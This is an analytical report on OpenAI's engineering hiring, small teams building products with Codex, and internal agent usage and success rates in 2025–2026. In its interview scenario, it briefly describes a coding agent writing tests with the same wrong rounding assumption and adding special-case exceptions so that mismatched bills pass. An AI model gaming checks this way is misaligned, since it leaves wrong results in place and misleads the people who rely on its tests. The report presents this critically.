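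The guide has no rule on using AI, although recruiters send candidates details before each test and could include one. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) advised candidates to practise with ChatGPT's voice mode, but that was for preparation. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* is more explicit, telling applicants to write their own first drafts before Claude refines them and to complete take-home tests without Claude unless told otherwise.

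### The test Altman described

According to Stellar Moments, Altman's idea was to give a candidate a task that one person could not have finished in two weeks a year earlier, then watch them do it in 10 to 20 minutes. The summary calls this "the new engineering interview at OpenAI", which overstates what he said. In Wallstreetcn's machine-translated transcript, Altman described this as something OpenAI would like to do, which fits his complaint about the existing interviews.

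Two working weeks are about 80 hours, so a candidate who finished in 20 minutes would be working about 240 times as fast. Nobody can read that much code in 20 minutes, so the test would mainly measure how well the candidate directs an agent and decides whether to trust the result.

### What OpenAI had changed by December 2026

The best evidence of change comes from Sulman Choudhry, head of engineering for ChatGPT. In March, *Inside OpenAI* (Ojstersek, 2026) reported that his organisation was starting to test candidates for AI literacy in a pilot. The organisation had also recently introduced an interview that combines product and technical questions. The candidate and interviewers take a problem centred on AI, discuss what the product should do and work out what systems it would need.

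Choudhry was well placed to know, so this is good evidence that some interviews had changed. But the candidate only has to design a product in conversation, not build it with an agent. It is also unclear from the article whether OpenAI introduced the interview before or after Altman's remarks.

Candidates' accounts suggest much less change. Exponent's *Software Engineer Interview Experience*, Exponent's *Software Engineer (New Grad) Interview Experience*, Glassdoor's *Software Engineer Interview* (2026) and other Glassdoor posts describe the tests in the table. The table gives the month of the interview if the candidate stated it, and otherwise the month of the post.

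| 2026 | Candidate | Reported tests | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | New graduate | Two coding interviews and a conversation about AI safety | Offer | Exponent |
| February | Software engineer | Debugging and system design | No offer | Glassdoor |
| Around spring | Senior engineer | A five-part problem about a spreading infection | No offer | Exponent |
| April | Software engineer | A puzzle about finding part of a string of text | Offer accepted | Glassdoor |
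| May | Software engineer | The infection problem, system design and other interviews | No offer | Glassdoor |
| May | Machine-learning candidate | Four one-hour coding interviews, two on machine learning | Did not reach the final stage | Glassdoor |
| May | Software engineer, Dublin | Designing a cache and a system for testing and releasing code | No offer | Glassdoor |
| June | Software engineer | Searching a sorted grid of numbers, and system design | No offer | Glassdoor |

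None of these candidates mentioned using AI in a test, and the senior engineer said that candidates couldn't even search Google. Each account is weak evidence on its own because the writer is anonymous, and the June post also praises a website that sells interview practice. Together they are more convincing because two accounts on different sites describe the same five-part problem. Those two accounts give different numbers of interviews, so they probably came from different people. But all the accounts date from June or earlier, so they wouldn't reflect any change in the second half of the year.

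OpenAI's recruiters advised candidates in 2025 not to rush and said that their reasoning mattered more than a correct answer. The senior engineer's experience also conflicted with this advice. The engineer explained the approach before writing any code, ran short of time, and concluded that the interview was "all about speed".

Job advertisements add little about how OpenAI selects candidates. OpenAI's advertisement *Applied AI Engineer, Codex*, for a post in Tokyo, says the engineer will often use Codex to build coding workflows for customers. That is to be expected in a job helping customers use Codex, and the advertisement doesn't show how OpenAI tests the skill.

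The latest confirmed change is a "mission interview", which OpenAI told Fortune in October it was piloting for marketing and human resources jobs. Someone from another team asks how the candidate would contribute to the company's mission. The interviewer assesses judgement and the ability to weigh trade-offs, and candidates are free to disagree with OpenAI. Forlini (2026) described it in *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates* as a way to standardise hiring while the company grew quickly.

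Forlini also put OpenAI's headcount at roughly 8,000, without naming a source. If that is an actual count, OpenAI reached its year-end target almost three months early, having added nearly 18 people a day since the March report. It would also have already passed the roughly 7,000 employees the other evidence suggests for the end of December. But news reports had been repeating the target of 8,000 since March, so Forlini may have used it instead of a current count.

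### The people OpenAI looks for

Choudhry said that ChatGPT's engineering organisation preferred a mix of very senior and very junior people. Many of its interns later join full-time, and it recruits graduates who have started small companies together. Anthropic has moved towards senior staff, and the share of junior engineers among its hires fell from 27% to 9% after 2025, according to *A proposal* (2026), a blog post on hiring junior engineers. Choudhry gave no comparable figures, so it is unclear how many junior people OpenAI hires.

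*Inside OpenAI's Engineering Culture* (Ojstersek, 2026) reported that his organisation also looks for both extreme generalists and extreme specialists. Codex makes it easier for generalists to work in unfamiliar areas, so someone who joins to write mobile apps may soon work on the whole product. One specialist, who wrote the WebRTC standard for live audio and video, leads a team of mostly generalists.

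Personal contacts matter too, especially for leadership jobs. One backend engineering applicant told Exponent that it took a month or two of persistence to get a first interview, even with a referral.

OpenAI's managers put less weight on writing code than the coding tests do. The notes to Metacast's 2026 podcast with Choudhry, *How OpenAI’s engineering org is reshaping teams, roles and workflows*, call "problem framing" the most critical skill for a modern engineer. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said people who do well at OpenAI can quickly understand an unfamiliar codebase, according to 龙 in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. He also values engineers who can state clearly what a system should do and which rules it must never break.

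### What an interviewer could see

One of OpenAI's own demonstrations suggests a suitable task. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) describes how staff had Codex rewrite a Kotlin tool in Rust, another programming language, using a written plan and a "watchdog" agent. They aimed for complete compatibility with the original.

For an interview, imagine a similar tool that calculates customers' monthly bills. The candidate has 20 minutes to rewrite it with an agent. A careful candidate might work like this:

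1. Run the old program on 10,000 past bills and save the results.
2. Have the agent list the program's rules for discounts, taxes and refunds, and correct any mistakes in the list.
3. Give separate agents separate parts, such as reading customer records and calculating tax.
4. Run the new program on the same 10,000 bills and compare the results.

Suppose 40 bills differ by one cent between the old program and the new one. The old program rounds an exact half cent to the nearest even cent, so $10.125 becomes $10.12, while the new one rounds it up to $10.13. The agent's tests all pass because the agent wrote them with the same wrong assumption about rounding. A good candidate finds the cause and has the agent correct the rule. A weaker one trusts the agent's tests, or lets it add exceptions for those 40 bills, which leaves next month's bills wrong.

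The infection problem tests different skills. The candidate writes a program that simulates an infection spreading from cell to cell across a grid, and must pass the tests for each part before starting the next. The program typically needs to copy the grid at each step, because otherwise a newly infected cell could spread the infection too early. The senior engineer lost time because they couldn't remember how to copy an array, which an agent would do immediately. Knowing why the copy is necessary would still help a candidate check the agent's work.

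| | Billing task with an agent | Infection problem without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the problem | Whether the candidate chooses sensible parts | Very little, because the interviewer supplies the parts |
| Checking the output | Whether the candidate looks for evidence beyond the agent's tests | Whether the code passes the interviewer's tests |
| Catching errors | Whether the candidate finds the agent's rounding mistake | How quickly candidates fix their own mistakes |
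| Possible distortion | A lucky or unlucky run by the agent | Having seen the question before |

The last problem with traditional tests is real. The June candidate on Glassdoor claimed to have practised the exact grid question a few days earlier.

### Would the test choose better engineers?

Altman's idea is a work-sample test, in which candidates do a piece of the job. OpenAI already uses something similar outside engineering. In March, a candidate in Sydney wrote on Glassdoor that they had to complete an assignment and present it to a member of the go-to-market team.

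Other companies have made this case for letting engineers use AI. Canva's *Yes, you can use AI in our interviews* argued that its old tests didn't allow tools that nearly half its frontend and backend engineers used every day. Meta planned to let some candidates use an AI assistant, according to 404 Media's *Meta is going to let job candidates use AI during coding tests*. Cawley (2026), in *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews*, reported that one manager at Anthropic stopped giving them because Claude was better at them. *A proposal* points out that this applied only to his team, though people often described it as company policy.

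A realistic test can still predict job performance poorly. To check, OpenAI would have to compare candidates' scores with their later job performance, which it could do only for the people it hired. Choudhry told Ojstersek that the new product interview was very informative but gave no such comparison.

Chance is a bigger problem when an agent does most of the work. If the agent fails one run in five for reasons unrelated to the candidate's instructions, one good candidate in five would fail a single task through bad luck. With two independent tasks, only one in 25 would fail both this way. Interviewers can judge the process as well as the result. Omnea's *AI in our programming interviews* lists how candidates break down problems, handle unusual cases and explain trade-offs. *AI-assisted coding interviews*, by the coaching firm Formation, cites a report that found that catching the AI's mistakes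 is among the strongest signs employers look for.

Candidates who have used coding agents at work, or could afford to practise with them, would have an advantage. That is partly fair, since the job requires the skill, but a test can also reward familiarity with a tool over ability. OpenAI used to interview iPhone app developers only in Swift, a newer programming language, and lost good engineers who knew the older Objective-C. After it allowed Objective-C, some of its best recent hires were people who might have struggled in Swift. Requiring Codex could similarly put off a strong engineer who normally uses Claude. Omnea avoids this by letting candidates choose any coding tool, or none.

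The trading firm Jane Street was more cautious. In the summer of 2026 it began trying interviews that involve using AI to produce code, but most of its interviews remained traditional. In *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*, the firm reassured candidates that they didn't need a polished method for working with agents. It wanted people with good instincts for building software, which it thought it could judge without AI.

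Jane Street also declined to describe the new interviews in detail because they might look different in six months. Altman's test would have the same problem, because it depends on what one person could do a year earlier, which changes as AI improves. An agent task that is demanding in January may be trivial by December, whereas a puzzle about searching a grid can stay in use for years. OpenAI would have to keep replacing its tasks, possibly before it knew whether people who did well on the old ones were good at their jobs.

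## Small engineering teams that built products with Codex

OpenAI's engineers have described several projects in which a few people built a product quickly, and the later ones relied heavily on Codex. These projects are the most concrete support for Altman's claim that AI lets fewer people do more. They are good evidence that agents speed up writing new software, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI can manage with fewer engineers.

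Four projects have useful public accounts. French-Owen helped launch Codex inside ChatGPT in May 2025, a few weeks after the command-line version came out. *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days* (Hum and Marsan, 2025) describes the Android version of OpenAI's video-making app. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which agents wrote all the code. The most recent project is Symphony, a tool for managing agents, which Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) presented in April in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*.

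| Project | People | Time | Output | Share of code by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex in ChatGPT | About 17, including 8 engineers | 7 weeks | No count of code | Not stated |
| Sora for Android | 4 engineers | 28 days | No count of code | About 85% |
| Internal product | 3 engineers, later 7 | 5 months | About 1 million lines and 1,500 pull requests | All |
| Symphony | One main builder | Not stated | Six times as many merged pull requests on some teams that used it | Not stated |

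### Codex and Sora for Android

AI seems to have had the smallest role in the Codex launch. French-Owen counts about 17 people on the team (8 engineers, 4 researchers, 2 designers, 2 go-to-market staff and a product manager), though he thanks 19 core colleagues by name. In seven weeks they built the isolated environments in which Codex runs code, adapted a model for editing files and gave the agent internet access. Internal coding tools were already useful by then, but French-Owen credits the result to a senior team working long hours. He thought the models of the time could work for minutes but not yet for hours.

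He also calculates that Codex produced about 78,000 public pull requests per engineer in its first 53 days, by dividing 630,000 pull requests by eight engineers. But Codex's users made those pull requests for their own projects, so the figure measures the product's popularity, not how much code the team wrote.

Hum and Marsan's team relied on agents far more. Between 8 October and 5 November 2025, four engineers took Sora for Android from a small internal prototype to a public launch. They had a version ready for OpenAI's staff after 18 days. The engineers designed the app's structure themselves, built the login and network connections, and then wrote a few complete features as examples for Codex to follow. Codex could also read the existing iPhone app's code and translate its logic for Android.

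The team tried asking Codex to build the whole app from the iPhone version in one go. The result worked, but it was unreliable and unpleasant to use, so they dropped it. They had better results when Codex first explained how the relevant code worked and drew up a plan, which an engineer corrected before coding began.

At the busiest point, one Codex session might be working on video playback, another on search and a third on error handling. The engineers soon had more code to review than they could comfortably handle, but they hardly needed to type any more. Every's *OpenAI Gave Us a Glimpse Into Their AI Coding Playbook* (2025) reports that Marsan broke his wrist in a bike race partway through the project and directed Codex by voice.

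The app reached first place in Google's app store on launch day, and Hum and Marsan report a crash-free rate of 99.9%, so the team doesn't seem to have gained speed by releasing an unreliable app. But OpenAI also had a reason unrelated to AI for keeping the team small. Hum and Marsan cite Fred Brooks, a computer architect who warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with.

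### How agents built a whole product

Lopopolo's team had an unusual rule, which was that no person could write any code. It started in late August 2025 with an empty repository (the store of a project's code and documents). Five months later, hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product, and a few outside testers had it too. The work went roughly like this:

1. Someone specifies what the software should do. A prompt is enough for a small change, while larger jobs get a written plan with a log of progress and decisions. When the team wanted its agent to learn users' preferences for data analysis, the product manager wrote a document on how the agent should question users and store their answers, according to the newsletter Product Growth.
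2. Engineers put everything the agent needs to know into the repository, because it can't see a Slack discussion or an unwritten habit. They first tried one long instruction file, but it went out of date and crowded out the task. About 100 lines now direct the agent to more detailed documents. Automatic checks enforce the structure of the code, and their error messages explain how to fix each violation.
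3. Several agents work in parallel, each with its own copy of the code and its own running version of the app. A single run can last more than six hours, often overnight.
4. Each agent tests its own change. To fix a bug, it reproduces the fault in the app, records a video of it, changes the code and records a second video of the app working. It can also read timings, so an engineer can ask for a start-up time under 800 milliseconds and the agent can check whether it has succeeded.
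5. Other agents review the change, and the first agent revises it until they approve. People may review it too but don't have to.
6. Background agents look for poor code and submit small repairs. Engineers used to do this themselves every Friday, which took a fifth of their week, but they couldn't keep up. They now write their standards down as rules that agents can check, such as using a shared function instead of writing a new one for the same job.

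The team had to adjust the fifth step, Lopopolo explained in Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*. The agent that wrote the code accepted every criticism from the reviewing agents, so it never finished revising some changes. The team told the reviewers to favour approval and allowed the author agent to reject or postpone their suggestions. By spring, most human review happened after the code was merged into the main branch, although a person still had to approve a test of the app before each release.

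The engineers' main job was to keep agents from repeating mistakes. For example, if the app froze because it waited forever for a reply from another computer, an engineer would have Codex add a time limit and write in the documentation that every network request needs one. Later agents would read the rule before writing code, and reviewing agents could check that the code followed it.

Lopopolo told Latent Space that during this preparation, he worked about ten times slower for the first month and a half than if he had written the code himself. Seven people on the team also had to meet for 45 minutes every day, about 9% of an eight-hour day, to explain what had changed. Even so, a colleague once replaced the tool that agents used to operate the app, and Lopopolo didn't know.

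### What the pull-request figures measure

Lopopolo reports an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. The team's 1,500 pull requests over five months come to about 10 per calendar day, or 14 per working day. The average per engineer depends on how soon the team grew from three people to seven.

| Average number of engineers | Per engineer, calendar day | Per engineer, working day |
|---|---|---|
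| 3 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The reported average of 3.5 best fits a team of three and a seven-day week. If other engineers joined well before the end, the actual average was lower.

The pace also changed a lot over the five months. Lopopolo told Latent Space that the team merged about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day at the end of December and between 5 and 10 in early January, after it switched to a newer model. If five engineers each merged seven per working day in January, they merged about 700 of the 1,500 in that month alone.

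By June, the rate had reached 70 pull requests per engineer per week, according to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026). Tessl gives the earlier rate as 3.5 per week, which would make this a twentyfold increase. That figure is almost certainly a mistake, because three engineers merging 3.5 a week each would have merged only about 230 pull requests in five months, far fewer than 1,500. At 3.5 a day, each engineer merged 17.5 in a five-day week, so the rate rose about fourfold, which is still a very large increase for six months.

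These rates don't measure the value of the work. For example, one engineer might find out why a search page is slow and fix it with a single pull request. Another might have an agent add a cache, which makes some results out of date, then repair those results, update the documentation and tidy up the code. The second engineer would have merged four pull requests for the same improvement.

Lopopolo's method makes extra pull requests like these more likely. His team merges quickly and corrects mistakes afterwards, because corrections take little effort while waiting holds up work. That may well be the right choice for an internal product, but a mistake and its correction count as two pull requests, and the background agents' repairs are counted too.

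The million lines of code are an even worse measure, because engineers writing the same product by hand would probably have needed far less code. The team sometimes had Codex write its own versions of functions already available in free libraries, because agents could more easily check and change code inside the repository. It also divided the app into about 500 packages to keep agents from interfering with each other, which Lopopolo admitted was excessive by normal standards for a seven-person team.

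This affects Lopopolo's boldest estimate, that the team built the product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Nobody built it by hand for comparison. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes all the slow early work. Tessl dates the ban on human-written code to June 2025, more than two months before the first code entered the repository. If the slow month and a half fell within the five months, the team must have worked about 14 times as fast as by hand for the rest of the period to average ten times as fast overall.

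The volume of code explains why people stopped reviewing everything. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, so an engineer responsible for 3.5 pull requests a day would have to read more than 2,300 lines. At 300 lines an hour, that would take nearly eight hours.

### Symphony and the limits of attention

Once agents wrote and reviewed the code, the engineers' attention became the main limit. Kotliarskyi and colleagues found that most people could manage three to five Codex sessions at once before switching between them became painful. With Symphony, the team lists its tasks on an ordinary project board, and Symphony starts an agent for every task that isn't waiting for another one to finish. Engineers look only at the results instead of supervising sessions. If an agent has taken a bad approach, the engineer can rewrite the task and have the agent start over.

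Some OpenAI teams merged 500% more pull requests in their first three weeks with Symphony. Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't name the teams or give their earlier totals, and three weeks is a short test. Some of the increase probably came from work nobody would have started before. Engineers began to hand Symphony speculative tasks because a failed attempt took almost none of their time, and a product manager and a designer could request features without touching the code. These experiments may be useful, but they don't replace work that OpenAI would otherwise have hired someone to do.

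The engineers behind Symphony are wary of pull requests as a measure. They call them "a means to an end" and point out that one task can produce several while another, such as an investigation, produces none.

Symphony's builder also tested it on a simple to-do app without first preparing the code for agents. He had one agent keep inventing new features for others to build. In *Building Symphony* on frantic.im, he describes the result as "total chaos", with agents breaking each other's work and getting stuck on conflicting changes. So a company can't get the large gains just by running more agents. They depend on preparation by engineers who know how to organise a software project.

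### From small teams to a smaller workforce

If the Sora app would otherwise have taken 12 engineers four months, or 48 engineer-months, then OpenAI saved about 44 engineer-months by using only about four. That is a little under four full-time jobs for a year. The company added about 1,900 people in 2025, and halving that number would take about 260 such projects a year. A handful of successful projects therefore matters for total headcount only if most engineering at OpenAI could speed up in the same way.

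These projects may not be typical. OpenAI, which sells Codex, published three of the four accounts on its own website. A team that lost a month to agents' mistakes would be less likely to write about it, and OpenAI would have little reason to publish the account. The projects also had unusually good staff. French-Owen thinks the Codex launch would have failed with a different group. When his team needed more help, it got two experienced ChatGPT engineers the next day, and the ChatGPT team had to do without them.

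The team sizes don't include the people outside the teams who did much of the necessary work. French-Owen credits the groups that ran OpenAI's computing infrastructure, trained its models and prepared its data. According to the newsletter Engineering Leadership, three to five teams worked on competing Codex prototypes. The four Sora engineers had a finished iPhone app to copy and working servers.

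Lopopolo's team had the opposite advantage of starting with an empty repository, which it could design around its agents. Most OpenAI engineers have to work in a huge shared codebase, with older code in many styles. Lopopolo warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment. His team was also building a desktop app, whereas a service like ChatGPT has to run almost without interruption for hundreds of millions of people.

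The accounts also end before most of the maintenance would begin. OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, less than six months after the Android launch, so nobody will learn how much work it would have taken to maintain the app for years. Two engineers maintaining it for three years would have put in 72 engineer-months, 18 times the work of building it. Agents might reduce that, but they might also write code that is harder to maintain. Lopopolo writes that his team doesn't yet know how well the structure of an agent-written product holds up over several years.

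The cost of agents is a weaker objection. Lopopolo has called it borderline "negligent" not to use a billion tokens a day, an amount Latent Space prices at roughly $2,000 to $3,000. Over 250 working days, that is $500,000 to $750,000 at market rates. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, and few engineers need that much. At the same price, the roughly 5 billion tokens used to build the Sora app would have cost $10,000 to $15,000, far less than four OpenAI engineers earn in a month.

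Agents may give OpenAI a reason to hire more engineers. New engineers normally slow a team down for a few months while they learn how everything works. On Lopopolo's team, they made the team faster within two weeks, according to Tessl, because the repository already contained what their colleagues knew. Output per engineer rose as the team grew from three to seven, though better models must explain some of that. If a new hire becomes useful that quickly and can direct several agents, the case for hiring that person is stronger than before. Lopopolo expects engineers to spend their time differently and doesn't predict fewer of them. In the spring, he told Latent Space that the group he works in was "certainly hiring."

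These projects could still slow hiring, because a manager who has seen four people launch an app in a month will find it harder to approve a team of 12 for the next one. But hiring wouldn't fall if OpenAI used the spare engineers to build more products.

### Whether the methods spread

Altman's defenders could accept most of this and reply that the projects tested methods that the rest of OpenAI then adopted. There is good evidence that the methods spread. Nicholson reports that by December 2025, more than 92% of technical staff used Codex and that it reviewed every internal pull request. Lopopolo's team advised the developers of the Codex app, which now includes some features his engineers first built for themselves, such as scheduled clean-up tasks. StaffEng's *A look inside an engineering team @OpenAI with Dylan Vassallo* describes how one engineering team holds weekly demonstrations so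 that everyone knows what Codex can currently do, and how staff share their methods in a Slack channel about AI adoption.

The gains do not seem to have spread as fully as the methods. Nicholson reports that engineers who used Codex merged about 70% more pull requests than others, far below Lopopolo's tenfold estimate. The comparison is also weak because fewer than 8% of technical staff were not using Codex, and they may have done different work, such as research that needs few pull requests. In that case, Codex explains only part of the gap.

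The 70% figure predates the newer models that helped Lopopolo's team quadruple its rate, so the typical gain was probably larger by mid-2026. A moderate gain across thousands of engineers would also affect hiring much more than a tenfold gain on one small team.

### Team size and managers

Engineering Leadership reports that the Codex team's most successful projects usually come from two or three people. Sometimes a single engineer plans a feature, builds it, announces it and improves it in response to users' comments. This evidence covers only the most successful projects in one part of OpenAI, so it doesn't establish that the company's teams are generally that small or that they have shrunk. OpenAI's accounts of small teams building products with Codex don't include the company's average team size or the number of people who report to each manager.

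OpenAI also had small teams long before it had useful coding agents. In the summer of 2022, its Applied group had about 30 engineers and a few designers and product managers. The group ran several products, including the image generator DALL·E 2 and paid access to GPT-3, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT Ship So Quickly?* A few of those engineers, with some researchers and designers, began work on what became ChatGPT.

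Agents could raise or lower the number of managers OpenAI needs, and it is hard to say which. French-Owen remembers ChatGPT's engineering managers as mostly hands-off even in 2025, and a manager can lead more engineers when they need little direction. But some engineers now do a good deal of management themselves. Lopopolo used to spend 50% to 70% of his time producing code. By June he spent about 30% on scheduling and staffing, and a similar share talking to customers.

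## How much work agents do inside OpenAI

By October 2026, OpenAI's researchers had agents running for several times as many hours as they worked themselves, and even the company's lawyers and recruiters used Codex far more than ChatGPT. OpenAI described this change in publications in June, September and November. These cover the whole company or its whole research organisation, so they are broader evidence than accounts of a few successful product teams. They leave little doubt that staff used agents much more as the year went on, but it is far less clear how much labour the agents saved. OpenAI does not appear to connect agent use to a decision to hire fewer people in any of the publications.

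### How Codex spread from engineers to lawyers

OpenAI published *How agents are transforming work*, a short account of the paper by Johnston and colleagues, on 25 June. They counted the output tokens that employees generated in ChatGPT and Codex, and used internal records to sort employees by job function. Automated classifiers labelled the requests by type of work, so the researchers didn't have to read anyone's messages.

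Until August 2025, the average employee produced less than 10% of their output tokens with Codex. Engineers switched first, and the average engineer was using mostly Codex by December. Lawyers and recruiters hardly used it in January 2026. Codex's share of their output tokens reached about 20% in early April, then jumped to about 75% within a month. OpenAI was running training sessions to get staff to use Codex at the time, so the jump was probably due partly to the company's encouragement and partly to better software.

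| Department | When Codex became the main AI tool | Median output tokens in June 2026, compared with November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | — | 56 times as many |
| Customer support | — | 32 times |
| Engineering | December 2025 | 27 times |
| Legal | About April 2026 | 13 times |
| Finance | About April 2026 | At least 10 times |
| Recruiting | About April 2026 | At least 10 times |

By June, the average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI produced more than 85% of their output tokens with Codex. Among legal staff at OpenAI's business customers, the average was 1.9%. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI isn't a typical workplace, because its employees know the models well, share tips constantly and can use them without limit. OpenAI has also reported that 95% of its employees use plugins, which connect Codex to other software, compared with 21% of active users at the customers that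 use AI most heavily.

Codex's share of all output tokens inside OpenAI was higher still, at 99.8%. Heavy users account for most of that total. Suppose nine employees each produce 10,000 tokens a week, 85% of them with Codex, and one heavy user produces 10 million, all with Codex. The average employee's Codex share is 86.5%, but Codex accounts for 99.9% of the group's tokens.

These figures measure growth in usage, not in finished work. A support employee might have used 400 tokens in November to draft a reply to a customer with ChatGPT. If an agent now looks up the account, reads the error logs and tests a fix before drafting the reply, it might use 12,800 tokens, 32 times as many, to answer the same customer, though the answer may be much better. Johnston and colleagues likewise attribute part of the growth to the switch from chat to agents. The multiples also don't rank departments by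 how much AI they used, because each one compares a department with its own starting point.

More than a quarter of the work that OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. For example, a finance analyst might have an agent write a script that combines the monthly accounts. That saves engineering time if an engineer would otherwise have written the script, but the analyst may have done without one before. Agents could even help headcount grow, since recruiters who can find and contact candidates faster can fill more vacancies.

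On 11 June, the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, employees ran it for about 71 hours a day, which is possible because one person can run many agents at once.

The share of OpenAI's staff using Codex rose from roughly 40% in August 2025 to nearly 98% by June, according to *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* in The Next Web. The Next Web objected that every number came from the company that sells the product. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was also one of the June paper's reviewers. Computers record tokens automatically, so there is little reason to doubt the counts. The larger gap is that the paper doesn't measure whether the agents did their work well. Its estimates of how long tasks would take a person come from a small sample of outside customers, and OpenAI calls them "directional rather than exact".

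### The research organisation in September

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, covers only the research organisation. OpenAI uses "researcher" broadly to include people who build research infrastructure or manage projects. It added up how long agents ran, valued their usage at list price and had an AI classifier judge whether they had completed the tasks researchers gave them. The usage figures cover most of the organisation's coding agents.

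Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' total working time. By mid-August, the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so each eight-hour human workday came with nearly 25 hours of agent time, slightly more than a single agent would produce by running day and night. The ratio measures running time, although *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) notes that it may sound like three additional researchers.

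Suppose a researcher starts a training run at 5 p.m. on Friday and has an agent check it every 20 minutes until 9 a.m. on Monday, restarting it if it crashes. Johnston and colleagues counted gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses as running time, so they would count all 64 hours, or eight agent-workdays. Without the agent, the researcher might have checked the run a dozen times for five minutes each, so the eight agent-workdays would have replaced one hour of human work. The agent could still be well worth having, because it would catch a crash at 3 a.m. that would otherwise waste hours of expensive computing.

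Agent use varied widely among researchers. The median researcher used agents modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at list price. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth a day.

OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics. The definition is also loose, because a system could meet it while failing at most such tasks or needing a lot of human help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

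The best evidence that agents saved labour is modest and comes from technical support. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knew of no other staffed channel that had become busier as a result. Agents were apparently answering questions that colleagues used to answer. The team that stopped its office hours used the time to improve other systems, so OpenAI got more engineering work from the same people, with no sign that it needed fewer of them.

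OpenAI also sorted the agents' output tokens by research activity. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, they wrote more of that code and also used far more tokens for technical help and for monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the total.

### Task success and spending in November

On 18 November, OpenAI published a follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that focused more on how well agents perform. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed a task without human help.

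| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | — | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | — | 25% (August to mid-October) |

The large difference between the last two rows makes some sense. When a training run goes wrong, the problem is usually visible in its metrics, and the agent mainly has to notice it. Code that serves a model to users has to run fast and work with many other systems, so there are more ways to get it wrong.

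These results suggest that the "research intern" is less capable than its name implies. A month after OpenAI announced it, agents failed or needed help on about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person half a day to a day. They presumably did worse on tasks that would take a person several days.

Usage kept rising quickly. The September amounts in this table are calculated backwards from the increases EconoTimes reported, and the October running time comes from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

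| 2026 | Agent-workdays per researcher workday | Median researcher, daily use at list price | 90th percentile, daily use at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June | Below 1 | — | — |
| Mid-August | 3.1 | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | — | About $1,500 | About $11,200 |
| October | 5.7 | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The October running-time figure is a daily average per researcher, so it may not be exactly comparable with August's. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for Epoch AI, Emberson fitted a trend to OpenAI's spending figures. A rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months fits a doubling roughly every month, although the median grew by only 62% between September and October.

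OpenAI listed shifts to more expensive models, and changes in model behavior and the surrounding software, as possible causes of the rise, so part of it may not reflect more work by agents. If a researcher switches to a model that costs twice as much per token and gives it the same tasks, the value of their daily usage can double.

In the report, OpenAI also classified researchers' contributions by research area and expressed them in workweeks, a proxy for time worked. Safety and alignment work rose 77% from January to September, the largest absolute rise of any area. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, employees who moved from other work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

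Researchers OpenAI interviewed had mixed opinions of their agents. They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. In the sample of ideas they discussed, they said people had come up with those behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than agents at coming up with ideas.

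### How a success rate can double without better agents

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October. That alone could produce the whole improvement. For example, if agents complete 60% of routine three-hour tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones, their overall success rate will rise when researchers give them a larger share of routine tasks, even if the agents get no better at either kind.

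| | Routine tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 26 of 100 | 74 of 100 | 23% |
| October | 72 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 46% |

The researchers in this example have learned what agents are good at, so they now do most of the unfamiliar work themselves. The doubled success rate doesn't reflect this. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person doesn't solve the problem, because one three-hour task can be much harder for an agent than another.

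The 46% success rate could also understate how much the agents improved if the tasks within each group became harder. OpenAI had found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level work over time. Stronger models came out during those months, so much of the improvement is probably real, but OpenAI's figures can't separate the effect of better agents from that of better delegation.

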